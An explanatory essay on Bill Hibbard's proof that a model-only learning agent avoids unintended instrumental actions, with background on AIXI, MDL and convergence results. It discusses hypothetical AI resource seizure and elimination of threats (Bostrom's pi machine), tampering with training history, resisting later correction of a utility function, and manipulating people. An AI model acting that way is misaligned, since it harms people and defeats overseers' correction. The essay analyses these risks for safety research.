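# Can an agent learn a model of its environment without unintended behaviour?

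## What is a model-learning agent, and what would count as unintended behaviour?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on its environment and receives information from it. A model-learning agent also uses its record of past actions and observations to build a model of the environment that predicts what comes next. Such agents may behave in ways their designers did not want, and the usual worry concerns agents that plan and act. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Bill Hibbard tried to separate learning from acting, and offered a proof that an agent that only learns a model and reports it takes no unintended actions. How much the proof covers depends on what such an agent computes and which behaviour counts as unintended.

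### Actions, observations and the history

The standard framework splits the world into an agent and an environment, which take turns. At each time step t the agent sends an action, aₜ, and the environment returns an observation, oₜ. After t steps the record reads

h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ)

and this record is the history. Imagine a program that runs a city's electricity grid. Its actions are switching commands and price changes, and its observations are meter readings and fault alarms. It has no other access to the grid. Whatever it concludes about the power lines, or about the habits of the people at the far end of them, it has to conclude from h.

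An environment model is a rule that assigns a probability to each observation, given the past and the agent's actions. Programs make convenient models because they can express nearly any regularity one could write down. For a program q and a history h, P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h in response to the actions in h.

Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which develops the earlier paper, works through a small example. The agent has two actions, a and b, the environment has two observations, 0 and 1, and the history is (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1). One candidate program ignores the actions and produces a 1 with probability 0.8 every time, so it generates this history with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A more elaborate candidate has two internal states, and its behaviour depends on its state and the agent's action. It could have produced the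 history by two routes through those states, with probabilities 0.024 and 0.2, for a total of 0.224.

The elaborate program fits better. But fit alone is a poor guide, since a program that merely lists the three observations fits perfectly and has learned nothing. So the agent also needs a prior probability for each program, which expresses how plausible the program was before any data came in. Hibbard's book uses 2^−|q|, where |q| is the program's length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the prior. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior probability, the plausibility of the program once the history is in:

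P(q | h) = P(h | q) × prior(q) / P(h)

The term P(h) is the same for every program, so it doesn't affect their ranking. In the small case, the elaborate program leads 0.224 to 0.128. But if it is even one bit longer than its rival, its score halves to 0.112 on the same scale and it loses. Three observations are too few to justify much extra complexity. If the same advantage persisted over thirty observations, the elaborate program could be about eight bits longer and still win.

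The choice of prior depends partly on the need to keep its sum over all programs finite. There are 2ⁿ bit strings of length n, so if each had a prior of 2⁻ⁿ, every length would contribute a total of 1 and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. Hibbard's 2012 paper avoids this by using 4^−|q|, which penalises length more heavily than 2^−|q|. The book avoids it by using a language in which no program is the beginning of another.

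### Averaging the models or picking one

An agent with many candidate models can keep them all and average their predictions, weighting each model by its current posterior. This average is called a Bayes mixture. The agent can instead pick the model with the highest posterior and discard the rest.

The most ambitious mixture comes from Ray Solomonoff's work on predicting sequences in the 1960s. Its candidates are all the programs that a universal computer can run, and the Solomonoff prior gives shorter programs exponentially more weight. Marcus Hutter later extended the idea from passive prediction to agents. In his version the programs are deterministic, so a program that gets one observation wrong is discarded, and the rest keep their weights. Uncertainty about the future then comes from differences between the remaining programs' predictions. Hibbard explains that Hutter traces the scheme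 to Epicurus, who recommended keeping every explanation consistent with the evidence, and Occam, who recommended favouring the simplest.

Picking one program follows Occam and ignores Epicurus. Hibbard writes the result as λ(h), the most probable program:

λ(h) = the program q that makes P(h | q) × prior(q) largest

The same rule has another life in statistics under the name of minimum description length, or MDL. The idea is to choose the model that gives the shortest code for the model and the data together. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the link: if a model gives the data probability P, there is a code that stores the data in about −log₂ P bits. Take logarithms in the definition of λ(h), with the prior 2^−|q|, and maximising the product becomes minimising

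|q| − log₂ P(h | q)

which is the length of the program plus the length of the data as encoded with its help. In the small case the elaborate program saves about 0.8 of a bit on the data, and so cannot repay one additional bit of program. With the 2012 prior the program's own length counts twice.

An agent that averages over its models can make very different predictions from one that picks the most probable model, even when both have the same evidence. Suppose three models of the grid have posteriors of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first predicts no failures tonight, and the other two predict that a substation will fail. The agent that picks the most probable model expects no failures, while the agent that averages puts the chance of a failure at 0.6.

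The main objection to the mixture is computational. Nobody can compute the sum exactly for Solomonoff's class, because no general procedure can tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce an answer (the halting problem). Hibbard therefore restricts the candidates to programs with a fixed memory limit and a source of random numbers, and shows that a machine can find λ(h) among them in finite time. He also says in the book that a machine could approximate the average over this restricted class as closely as one likes in finite time. Choosing a single program therefore seems more a convenience than a necessity, and it affects how far to trust the model.

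An agent may not need a complete program for the world. In feature reinforcement learning, Hutter's scaled-down counterpart to the universal approach, a feature map Φ compresses each history into one of a limited number of states, and the agent learns how those states follow one another. For example, in chess against an opponent with a fixed way of playing, Φ can keep the board position and discard the moves that led to it.

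### From a model to actions

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, shows what must be added to a model to produce actions. AIXI is a reinforcement-learning agent. Each of its observations includes a number, the reward, and it aims to collect as much reward as it can over time. It turns a mixture into an action in three steps.

1. It predicts. For each action open to it, the Solomonoff-style mixture gives a probability for every observation that might follow.
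2. It evaluates. For each action it adds up the rewards it can expect, on the assumption that it will also choose its best action at every later step. Rewards further off usually count for less.
3. It takes the action with the highest total.

The second step carries almost all the labour. Hibbard compares it to a giant game of chess against the environment: the agent considers its move, every possible reply, its best answer to each reply, and so on down a tree that branches at every step. In symbols, where ha is the history h followed by the action a, and hao is the same with the observation o added,

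value(ha) = Σₒ P(o | ha) × value(hao)

value(h) = reward(h) + γ × maxₐ value(ha)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. The same equations serve for an agent with some other score in place of reward. The general name for such a score is a utility function.

AIXI will experiment even though these equations include no instruction to do so. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Hutter among its authors, point out that an action which reduces the agent's uncertainty often leads to more reward later, so it already scores well in the second step. AIXI stops exploring once it expects no further benefit. They also explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent collects more expected reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily, though another agent may do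 better in a particular environment.

No computer can run AIXI, because computing its mixture would require solving the halting problem. Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no program can produce a series of guesses at its behaviour that is sure to settle eventually on the right answer. Agents that come within any chosen margin of AIXI's performance are limit computable, but still far from practical. Theorists use AIXI as a standard they can prove things about.

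Hibbard's first-stage agent, the model-only learner, only takes a finished history h, computes λ(h) and reports it. It has no planning, so it never predicts the results of its actions or compares them.

### The machine that computes pi

Even an agent with a harmless task might cause harm. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) considers a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. More hardware would let it calculate more decimals, and anyone able to switch it off could stop it. In many situations, it would therefore have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate threats to itself. Humans could count as threats, and their bodies contain matter the machine could use. Bostrom's general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims,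 such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, because these aims help with a wide range of final goals.

Giving an agent a modest goal does not prevent unintended behaviour. In Bostrom's example, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep spending resources on checking the count, as long as it has nothing better to do and each check makes success very slightly more certain.

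Like computing pi, finding the most probable program is a long calculation that would go faster on more machines. If computing pi can give an agent a reason to seize hardware, it is fair to ask why computing λ(h) would not.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro called such tendencies "basic AI drives". Bostrom preferred to call them instrumental goals and values, because "drive" suggests a psychological urge that willpower sometimes resists. Most people file a tax return for good instrumental reasons, he remarked, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Hibbard rejected "goals" as well and called them unintended instrumental actions. The mathematical framework has a utility function, a model of the environment and a choice of actions. It has no separate drives or secondary goals, because the utility function already expresses the agent's entire motivation. A pi-computing machine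 that takes over a power station does so because that action scores highest.

This changes what one has to check. One asks which actions the agent has available and whether a given unwanted action would raise its score, without needing to look for a hidden wish for power inside the agent. Hibbard's test case is an agent that might take computing resources away from people. If its utility function rises with human health and well-being, an action that damages them will not look attractive to the agent. For an agent with almost no actions available, the check should be short, which makes a proof about the model-only learner look feasible.

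### Four things that can go wrong

"Unintended behaviour during learning" can mean at least four things, and the grid example illustrates each one. Suppose the program on the grid is a model-only learner, so other agents do the switching and it only studies the record.

The learner might do something other than report, such as copy itself onto the grid operator's other computers to speed up its search, or interfere with the engineer who comes to shut it down. These would be unintended instrumental actions in Hibbard's sense, which are the main subject of his proof.

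The learner might report a misleading model, either by misreporting its model or by accurately reporting a bad one. Hibbard's proposition states that the learner will report λ(h) accurately, which rules out a false report. But λ(h) is only the most probable program given the history, so it can still be a bad model. If the history covers five mild summers, the program may be badly wrong about a heatwave, and an accurate report of it will contain the same errors.

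Gathering the data might also harm people. A learner can infer little about the effects of actions from a history that contains none, so some agent has to act. Hibbard gives this job to surrogate agents, separate from the learner and from one another, which talk with people and supply the actions in the record. He describes them as safe, and his proof assumes that they are. On the grid, the surrogates might overload a line to find out how much it can carry, and black out a hospital. The learner would have no part in this beyond reading the record afterwards. Exploration of this kind can lead into what Leike calls traps, situations from which an agent cannot recover.

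Finally, the report may have effects that nobody wanted. Suppose the model correctly implies that power will run short in January, and the operator publishes it. Households panic and buy heaters and fuel, which brings the shortage forward to November. Hibbard argues that his learner makes no predictions and so will not predict the effects of its report. That is a good reason to think it will not choose a report for the sake of its effects, but the report can still have them. In his design the report is meant to have very large effects, because a second agent, which acts in the world, uses the model to work out what humans value.

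A proof about one of these does not cover the others. A learner that cannot act can still produce a wrong model, and a correct model may come from experiments that should never have been run. Even a correct model learned from harmless data can cause a panic when people read it. Hibbard's proposition covers extra actions and false reports, and both parts depend on how he defines the learner.

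## Can an agent that only learns be proved free of unintended actions?

Hibbard designed the model-only learner as a step towards an AI that acts in the world and shares human values, since such an AI would have no motive for actions that people hate. Someone would first have to tell it what those values are, and people are bad at describing them. In his book, Hibbard cites an experiment described in a survey by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm. Men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and the experimenters then handed them their choice, but sometimes secretly swapped it for the other photograph. Many of the men happily explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down.

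Automatic translation suggested a way round this. Programs built on rules written by expert linguists translated poorly, while those that learned from large samples of real language did better. Perhaps a program could learn values in the same way, from what people say and do. But this would take a very capable AI, and the danger is a very capable AI that does not yet know what people value. Hibbard calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

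He answers it with two agents in sequence. The model-only learner studies the history for a period that its designers choose, then reports a model of the world that includes each person and what that person values. A second agent then acts, using a utility function computed from the model. The delay also lets the designers wait for a better draft of the utility function before any agent acts on it. An agent that acts on a rough draft may calculate that later corrections would lower its score by the draft's own standard, and so try to prevent them.

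The paper won a prize at AGI-12, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Oxford in December 2012. The Singularity Institute gave the prize for work that raises awareness of the dangers of AI and makes technical progress on them, according to *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize* (Hobson, 2012). In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) wrote that people had largely forgotten the paper.

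### Finding the most probable program

The learner's whole job is to find λ(h), the program whose fit to the history, multiplied by its prior, gives the highest score. In the small example, the one-state program produces the history (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1) with probability 0.128. The two-state program starts in a state s₀ and can also visit a state s₁, which gives it two routes:

- It stays in s₀ for the first two observations and then moves to s₁, with probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024.
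- It moves to s₁ at once, returns to s₀ and moves to s₁ again, with probability 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.2.

It cannot do both on the same run, so the probabilities add up to 0.224.

Hibbard gives no lengths for these programs. Suppose the one-state program is 10 bits long, the two-state program is 12, and a table that just lists the three observations is 15.

| Program | Length | P(h \| q) | Score with prior 2^−length | Score with prior 4^−length |
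|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 10 bits | 0.128 | 0.000125 | 0.00000012 |
| Two states | 12 bits | 0.224 | 0.0000547 | 0.000000013 |
| Table | 15 bits | 1 | 0.0000305 | 0.0000000009 |

The one-state program leads the two-state program by about 2.3 to 1 with the prior from the book, and by about 9 to 1 with the prior from the 2012 paper.

Hibbard proves that the search for the best program ends, even though there are infinitely many programs. For any finite history, a programmer can write a table that reproduces the observations exactly. If the table is n bits long, its score is 1 × 2⁻ⁿ, so the best program must score at least that much. Any program longer than n bits has a prior below 2⁻ⁿ, and P(h | q) can't exceed 1, so it must score less than the table. The search can therefore ignore these programs, which leaves a finite number to check.

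Each check also has to finish, so besides limiting memory, Hibbard requires every loop to run for a number of rounds set before it starts. A computer can then work out P(h | q) by adding up the routes, as with 0.024 and 0.2. The 2012 proof is the same, except that it uses 4⁻ⁿ in place of 2⁻ⁿ.

In the example, the table limits the search to programs of at most 15 bits, and there are 65,534 strings of that length or shorter. Once the search reaches the one-state program, the limit drops to 12 bits, because a program of 13 bits or more can score at most 0.000122 and so cannot beat it.

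Longer histories require far more computation. A table for a hundred unpredictable yes-or-no observations needs about a hundred bits, and there are more than 10³⁰ strings of that length. Each extra observation roughly doubles the work. Hibbard says that the method is impractical and that he wanted a definition a machine could compute in principle.

The definition also doesn't specify how to break ties. Suppose every action in the history is a and every observation is 1. One program outputs 1 for both a and b, and another outputs 1 for a and 0 for b. In a language that spells out the reply to each action, the two programs have the same length and score but make opposite predictions about b, so either could be λ(h). A rule such as "take the first in alphabetical order" would determine which program the learner reports, but wouldn't make that program any more likely to be right. Such ties will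 tend to occur where the history provides the least evidence, including about the effects of untried actions.

### The argument that it will do nothing else

Hibbard's proposition is that the learner will report λ(h) accurately and will take no other, unintended instrumental action. The proof takes up one paragraph. Broken into lines, it goes roughly like this:

1. Actions, the utility function and predictions are all defined in the planning equations, and the learner does not use those equations.
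2. It does have something like a utility function, namely the score, and something like an action, namely reporting the program with the highest score.
3. A program's score depends only on the program and the history.
4. The history is over before the learner computes and reports anything, so the report cannot affect it.
5. The learner therefore cannot do better by reporting an inaccurate model.
6. The history may contain enough information to predict how people will use the report. But the learner makes no predictions, so it will not predict any effects of its report.

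Lines 3 to 5 rely on the fixed history, while lines 1 and 6 rely on the absence of forecasts. The two arguments are separate and do not carry equal weight.

The fixed history removes one motive for a false report. If a learner were scored on how well its model matched next month's observations, and could also plan, it might raise its score by announcing a power shortage that the announcement would cause. Hibbard's score can't be raised this way because it depends on a history that is already fixed. In the small example, reporting the two-state program scores 0.0000547 instead of 0.000125, however people react to the report.

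However, a fixed target doesn't remove the motive to seize resources. The digits of pi are fixed, yet Bostrom's pi machine has a reason to take over hardware. λ(h) is similar. Every program's score is fixed once the history ends, but finding the highest could take longer than the universe has existed. A planner trying to report the best program would want more computers for the search. It might also tamper with the stored copy of the history, since a blank file is very easy to model. Lines 3 to 5 do not exclude either action.

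The argument therefore rests mainly on the absence of forecasts, and it succeeds for the learner as Hibbard defines it. The learner never lists "take over the data centre" among its options or estimates what would follow. It goes through the programs, calculates how probable each one makes the past, and reports the best. It runs the candidate programs only over steps already in the record. The learner has no step that runs the winning program forward to forecast next year, though whoever receives the program can do this.

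The proof seems to have drawn little detailed criticism in print. *Advanced nonagent*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, provides a useful test, although it doesn't mention Hibbard. It divides a standard agent's work into five steps: observing, building a model, forecasting the effects of possible actions, choosing among them, and carrying out the choice. It then discusses what happens when a designer removes some of these steps.

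In one case, a designer lets an AI output only text and treats that text as advice. The AI is still an agent if it chooses its words by forecasting their effect on readers, because writing is then how it acts. Hibbard's learner avoids this because it chooses its report by a score on past data, not because its output channel is narrow.

Another of Arbital's cases is harder for Hibbard. An AI that only computes probabilities may be unable to manage its own computation, because it can't choose what to think about next by considering the results. Arbital compares such an AI to a rock, which is safe but useless. An exhaustive search has no such choices to make because it tries everything, but nobody can run one on a history of useful length. A practical learner would have to decide which kinds of program to try, when to abandon a candidate and how to divide up its memory. If it made these decisions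 by forecasting their results, line 1 would no longer be true of it. The forecasts might be harmless and never concern anything beyond the next block of memory, but Hibbard's proof wouldn't cover that learner, and someone would need to show that its forecasts stayed within those limits.

Hibbard admits that his result may seem obvious, but he reasonably thinks it worth proving because unintended behaviours are so subtle. The proof also identifies which parts of an agent to leave out. However, he sometimes claims more than it supports. In the paper's closing discussion he describes the learner as free of "unintended behavior", and in the book he says that it cannot pose any danger to humans. The proposition rules out only false reports and instrumental actions, not other dangers such as an electrical fire in the machine room.

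### What the proof takes for granted

The proposition holds under at least five conditions.

1. **The learner finds the exact maximum.** A search that stops early may report some other program. Later in the book, Hibbard accepts that real systems must approximate. He suggests estimating the errors and delaying the second agent until they fall below a set limit.
2. **It reports once.** A later history would include whatever people did in response to the first report, so line 4 would fail for the series as a whole. The second agent in Hibbard's design does relearn its model, perhaps at every time step.
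3. **Someone else gathers the data.** The proof starts from a finished history and does not consider how anyone produced it.
4. **The report is the learner's only effect on the world.** A physical computer also uses electricity and occupies machines that other people may want.
5. **"Accurate" means highest-scoring.** It does not mean true. It doesn't even pick out the same program under both of Hibbard's priors. Suppose one program fits the history three times as well as another but is one bit longer. The prior from the book favours the longer program by 3 to 2, and the prior from 2012 favours the shorter one by 4 to 3. Two learners could each report accurately, in Hibbard's sense, and contradict each other.

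The need for an exact maximum is probably the largest gap between the proof and any machine that someone could build. The need for outside data matters most for people's safety, because it means other agents must do the dangerous part of the work.

### The surrogates

Those other agents are the surrogates. In the 2012 paper, Hibbard describes many surrogates, each about as intelligent as a human. In the book, each surrogate communicates with only one person.

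To explain the restriction, Hibbard invents a company called Omniscience, which supplies everyone with an electronic companion. The companions connect to a central server, which combines what it learns about each customer into a model of society too complex for any human to understand. The server can use this model to work out who influences whom and predict which ideas will spread. The chief executive can't understand the model, gives up, and tells the server to maximise profits. A surrogate that talks to one person and never to other surrogates would not develop a model of society, so Hibbard concludes that it could not pose the same threat.

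A surrogate could still pose other threats. It would only need to know a widower to talk him out of his savings. People also tell their companions about their families, their colleagues and the news, so a surrogate would learn something about society second-hand. Keeping the surrogates apart also does not make their mistakes independent. If they were all copies of one program that gave dangerous advice about insulin, many people with diabetes could receive the same bad advice on the same day, even if the surrogates never communicated.

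Hibbard doesn't explain how to make the surrogates safe. He says that their utility functions may differ from the second agent's, but doesn't say what they should contain. An agent that talks with someone every day needs a good idea of what would harm that person. This is very close to the knowledge of human values that the two-stage design was supposed to provide, so the chicken-and-egg problem returns.

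The problem does return in a smaller form. Engineers have a better chance of supervising a human-level system with one listener than a superhuman system with a billion, and they can test the human-level system on volunteers first. The design may well be an improvement for that reason. But the surrogates plan and act, so the proof about the learner doesn't apply to them.

Making the surrogates cautious also limits what the learner can observe. The second agent will need to predict the effects of large actions, such as damming a river or changing how hospitals treat a disease, but the surrogates mainly hold conversations. The learner also observes the physical world, so it can watch people build dams. For actions that neither people nor surrogates have tried, though, several programs may fit the record about equally well. More adventurous surrogates would leave fewer actions untried but put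 more people at risk.

Hibbard separates the surrogates so that none can form a model of society, but the learner receives all of their conversations, forms such a model, and reports it. The learner does nothing else with the model, but anyone who obtained the report would have much of what made Omniscience dangerous. In the 2012 paper Hibbard concedes that his design is "intrusive and manipulative", and says that this seems likely with any superhuman AI. The book suggests openness about the system and a contract in which people agree to let it model them in return for a say in what it does.

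### The agent that acts

The second agent, which Hibbard calls πm in the paper and π_act in the book, has the planning machinery that the learner lacks. Its utility function comes from the people inside the reported model. The designers list everyone alive at the handover, and the agent judges a possible future by asking the modelled version of each person to rate it between 0 and 1. It combines the ratings so that raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one.

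In Hibbard's design, the agent shows the future to the modelled people as they were at the handover. They explore it through an interactive simulation and rate it by the values they held then. Hibbard considers asking them as they would be in that future, but rejects this because the agent could then raise its score by changing people until they were easy to please. Keeping to the original list of people also prevents the agent from raising its score by creating new people who are easily satisfied. In his 2019 note, Hibbard says one weakness of the paper is that it didn't refer to existing research on inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers what someone wants from their behaviour.

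Hibbard writes that he "cannot offer a proof" that the second agent avoids all unintended behaviours. He gives two reasons to doubt the modelled people's ratings of futures: they visualise a future without living through it, and human preferences are not consistent enough to form a proper utility function.

He does make a more limited argument that no unintended instrumental action will cause human extinction. He reasons that every sane person rates extinction close to the minimum, so the agent's utility function will too, and that the agent takes only actions that raise its utility.

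The conclusion goes too far, because the agent rejects only actions that its model predicts will lead to extinction. If the model is wrong about what an action does, the agent may choose a disastrous one even though it correctly represents everybody's wish to stay alive. In a small example from Hibbard's book, an agent that mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer may shoot itself in the head while trying to dry its hair. The second agent first learns about the world from the learner's report, and Hibbard's proof would allow that report to describe the pistol as a hair dryer if the program that described it that way had the highest score.

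## Does the learner arrive at a correct model?

Whether the learner's report describes a pistol as a hair dryer depends on how good a model λ(h) is. A correct model could mean the true program, which generates the observations, or any program that predicts as well as the true one. The second is enough for most purposes, since an agent deciding whether to pull the trigger only needs to predict what will happen. Hibbard shows that the learner may never find the true program, however long the history. Hutter has proved that its predictions still converge to the true ones if the true program is among the candidates. But his theorem covers only the way of acting that produced the data, and the learner may need an impractically long history to predict well.

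### Why the true program may never win

Suppose that some program q generates the history. Hibbard gives several reasons why λ(h) may still be a different program.

One way the learner can arrive at a wrong model is through bad luck. The true program uses random numbers, so it sometimes produces an unrepresentative history. For example, a fair coin comes up heads ten times in a row about once in a thousand tries. A learner that sees this will prefer the program "always heads" to the true one, unless "always heads" is at least ten bits longer. More tosses will soon correct the mistake.

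If a shorter program behaves exactly like q, more tosses won't lead the learner to q. Both programs give every possible history the same probability, and the shorter one has the higher prior, so the learner always prefers it to q. This is harmless, because the shorter program is an equally correct model.

An unlucky start can also mislead the learner permanently. Suppose that a warning light comes on with probability 0.1 when engineers first switch on the grid, and that the light never matters again. A rival program of the same length puts that probability at 0.9 and otherwise agrees with the true program. If the light comes on, the rival's score becomes nine times the true program's. Every later observation multiplies both scores by the same factor, so this ratio never changes, and the learner has a one in ten chance of holding the wrong program forever.

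In this case the mistake does not harm later predictions. In general, a rival program can stay ahead of the true program forever only if it keeps giving the data nearly as much probability as the true program does, because if it kept making clearly worse predictions it would eventually lose its lead.

### Ruling out the rivals

Hibbard first shows that only finitely many rivals matter. If a rival's prior is β times the true program's, then in any history where the rival leads, the true program's probability is less than β times the rival's. Across all such histories of a fixed length, the rival's probabilities add up to at most 1, so the true program's add up to at most β. The rival's chance of leading at any given time is therefore at most β. If the true program is 20 bits long, that chance is at most 1 in 1,024 for a 30-bit rival. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL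 for Online Prediction*, prove the stronger result that the rival's chance of ever catching up is also at most β.

The priors of all the programs add up to at most 1, so the programs outside a large enough finite group have an arbitrarily small total prior, and therefore an arbitrarily small chance of being chosen. This group may be enormous. For example, if the true program is 20 bits long and the tolerance is 1 per cent, the programs outside the group must have a total prior below about one in a hundred million.

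The next step is to rule out the rivals inside the group. Hibbard proves that a rival is eliminated if some statistic settles at one value under the true program and at another under the rival. Suppose an alarm follows 30 per cent of price rises under the true program and 20 per cent under the rival. After 10,000 price rises, the observed share has a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point under either program, so a cutoff at 25 per cent is more than ten standard deviations from both means. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/L² of any distribution lies L or more standard deviations from its mean. If the two programs have equal priors, the rival therefore has less than a 2 per cent chance of ranking above the true program, by Hibbard's argument, and that chance keeps falling as the history grows.

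Hibbard's statistics are the frequencies of short patterns of actions and observations, which have to settle at fixed values. Each candidate program has a fixed amount of memory and so a finite number of internal states. When it is fed random actions, it moves among these states with probabilities that depend only on its present state, which makes it a Markov chain. An essential communicating class is a set of states that the program cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. Hibbard needs to assume that each program has exactly one such class. The program then always ends up in that class, and the share of time it spends in each state settles at a fixed value regardless of how it started. The frequency of every pattern therefore settles too.

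If the true program and all the candidates have a unique essential communicating class, any rival that the learner keeps choosing must, in the long run, produce every finite pattern as often as the true program does. A difference in any pattern's frequency would rule the rival out. Hibbard concludes that λ(h) and the true program will come to behave very similarly.

That result is useful, but long-run frequencies can omit important behaviour. Suppose the grid's main transformer will one day burn out and nobody can replace it. The burnt-out states then form the only class that the grid can't leave, so the long-run frequencies describe only the grid after the failure. Two programs could match on every long-run frequency and still disagree about how the working grid behaves. If the transformer can fail in two different permanent ways, there are two such classes and the result doesn't apply.

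Hibbard's averages also give every sequence of actions equal weight, which is equivalent to choosing each action uniformly at random, so every action occurs repeatedly. Surrogate agents that spend their time in conversation do not choose actions this way.

### Hutter's theorem

In *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, Hutter (2009) drops the assumption about states. His theorem covers any countable class of models, meaning a class whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as programs can. If the class contains the true source of the data, then with probability 1 the predictions of the model that MDL selects converge to the true predictions in total variation.

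The total variation distance between two models is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. The event may concern the endless future, such as "the grid never fails again", so the theorem covers much more than forecasts for tomorrow. It also covers a predictor that stops learning after training, which is roughly how the model-only learner's report is meant to work. The theorem doesn't require the world to return to its earlier states. Hutter mentions volcanic eruptions that permanently change the climate, and drivers who are inattentive for one second.

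The theorem is easiest to understand when nothing is random. Put the candidates in order of simplicity and let the learner always use the first one that fits the data. Suppose the list begins like this:

1. 1, 1, 1, 1, …
2. 1, 0, 1, 0, …
3. 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …

Suppose also that the third candidate is true. The learner starts with the first candidate and correctly predicts a 1. It then predicts another 1 but sees a 0, so it moves to the second candidate. That candidate also predicts a 1, but the learner sees another 0 and moves to the third, which always predicts correctly. Each mistake eliminates at least one candidate, so if the true one is number m on the list, the learner makes at most m − 1 mistakes about the next observation.

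Predictions about the whole future are harder. Suppose the simplest candidate predicts that a machine will always work, while the true one predicts that it will work for n days and then stop forever. The learner will be wrong about the machine's future until day n, and n can be arbitrarily large. It makes only one mistake about the next observation, but that may be the mistake that matters. Convergence "with probability 1" puts no limit on how long the learner takes to converge.

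When the programs are random, one wrong forecast no longer rules out a program. The proof instead uses the ratio of the probability a rival program gives the data to the probability the true program gives it. This ratio converges with probability 1. If the limit is zero, the true program eventually overtakes the rival for good. If the limit is above zero, the rival may remain a candidate, but its predictions must converge to the true program's.

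That last step extends a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, often called the merging of opinions. If a forecaster gives positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive, then with probability 1 its predictions about the entire future merge with the true ones. A Bayes mixture meets this condition if the true program is one of its components, because it gives every event at least w times its true probability, where w is the true program's prior. MDL needed a longer proof because the selected program can keep changing. Hutter also had to handle infinitely many complex rivals. He combines them into one, then bounds the probability that MDL keeps selecting them, much as Hibbard does for a single rival.

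A learner's predictions can converge to the correct ones even if it keeps the wrong program. In an example from Poland and Hutter, the true program always outputs 0 and has a prior of 1/8. A rival program, with the remaining prior of 7/8, outputs 1 with a probability that starts at 1/2 and halves at each step. The rival's score never falls below about 0.25, while the true program's score stays at 0.125, so the learner never switches to the true program. By the tenth step, however, the rival's forecast is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. Poland and Hutter also construct a rival to a fair coin whose score keeps crossing the true program's, so that with probability at least 3/4 the learner switches between the two forever.

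### How long it takes

Poland and Hutter measure the speed of learning by adding up errors. At each step, they square the gap between the predicted and the true probability of each possible observation. They add these squares over all steps, then average over the histories that the true program might produce. If the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero.

For a model selected by MDL, the total squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities is at most 21 × 2^K, where K is the code length of the true program in bits. For a Bayes mixture, it is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true program, a bound that goes back to Solomonoff. For forecasts k steps ahead, Hutter multiplies both bounds by k. His paper states them for unsquared gaps, but the theorems behind them use squared gaps. The following figures are for a 20-bit true program with a prior of 2⁻²⁰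 and k = 1.

| | Bound on total error | With a 20-bit true program | Forecasts off by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDL | 21·k·2^K | about 22 million | at most about 2.2 billion |
| Bayes mixture | k·ln(1/w) | about 14 | at most about 1,400 |

The last column is each bound divided by 0.1², which is an upper limit on the expected number of bad forecasts of any one observation. If the grid reports once a minute, 1,400 readings take about a day and 2.2 billion take more than 4,000 years. The prior from Hibbard's 2012 paper doubles K, which raises the MDL bound to about 23 trillion but the mixture bound to only 28.

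Poland and Hutter show that the true gap can be nearly as large as these upper limits. Suppose there are 1,000 equally probable programs for a transformer that in truth never fails. One program predicts that it will never fail, and each of the others predicts that it will fail for good on a different day, from day 1 to day 999.

- Poland and Hutter apply a form of MDL that looks for the best program for each possible next observation. Each morning, the best program for "it fails today" scores exactly as well as the best program for "it works today". The forecast is therefore 50:50 for 999 days, and the total error is about 500.
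- The mixture puts the chance of failure at 1 in 1,000 on the first day, and this rises to 1 in 2 only on the last. The total error is less than 1.3.
- A learner that picks one program, as Hibbard's does, faces a tie among all the programs that still fit. If it breaks the ties badly, it will announce a failure every morning for 999 days.

In a deterministic world, a mixture that predicts by weighted majority loses at least half of its remaining weight with each mistake, so it makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, where w is the true program's prior weight. If the true program is the millionth on the list and the prior falls with the square of a program's position, the mixture makes at most about 40 mistakes, while the learner that works down the list could make 999,999.

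The gap isn't always this harmful. Poland and Hutter also consider a class containing only a fair coin and coins with various biases. MDL's total error can again be far larger than the mixture's, but here each error soon becomes small and then takes a very long time to disappear. They call this behaviour tolerable and the kind of error in the transformer example critical. For independent, identically distributed data, they cite results that guarantee the milder behaviour if the priors fall quickly enough. They don't know of a similar guarantee for more general worlds, and they conclude that MDL users should choose the class and the prior with care.

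These results suggest that the mixture, though it often takes more computation, would have been the better choice for Hibbard's learner, which is meant to have a correct model before anything acts.

### When the truth is not among the candidates

Everything so far depends on the truth-in-class assumption, that the real environment is one of the models the learner considers. Leike calls research that makes this assumption the realizable paradigm.

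A learner can settle on a wrong model when the true one is not among its candidates. Suppose a machine breaks down on 30 per cent of days, at random, and the learner has only two candidates, one with a breakdown rate of 10 per cent and one with a rate of 50 per cent. The second fits a long record better, so the learner will settle on it and overestimate the rate by 20 percentage points. More data will only strengthen its preference. A Bayes mixture won't help, because its weight will concentrate on the same candidate.

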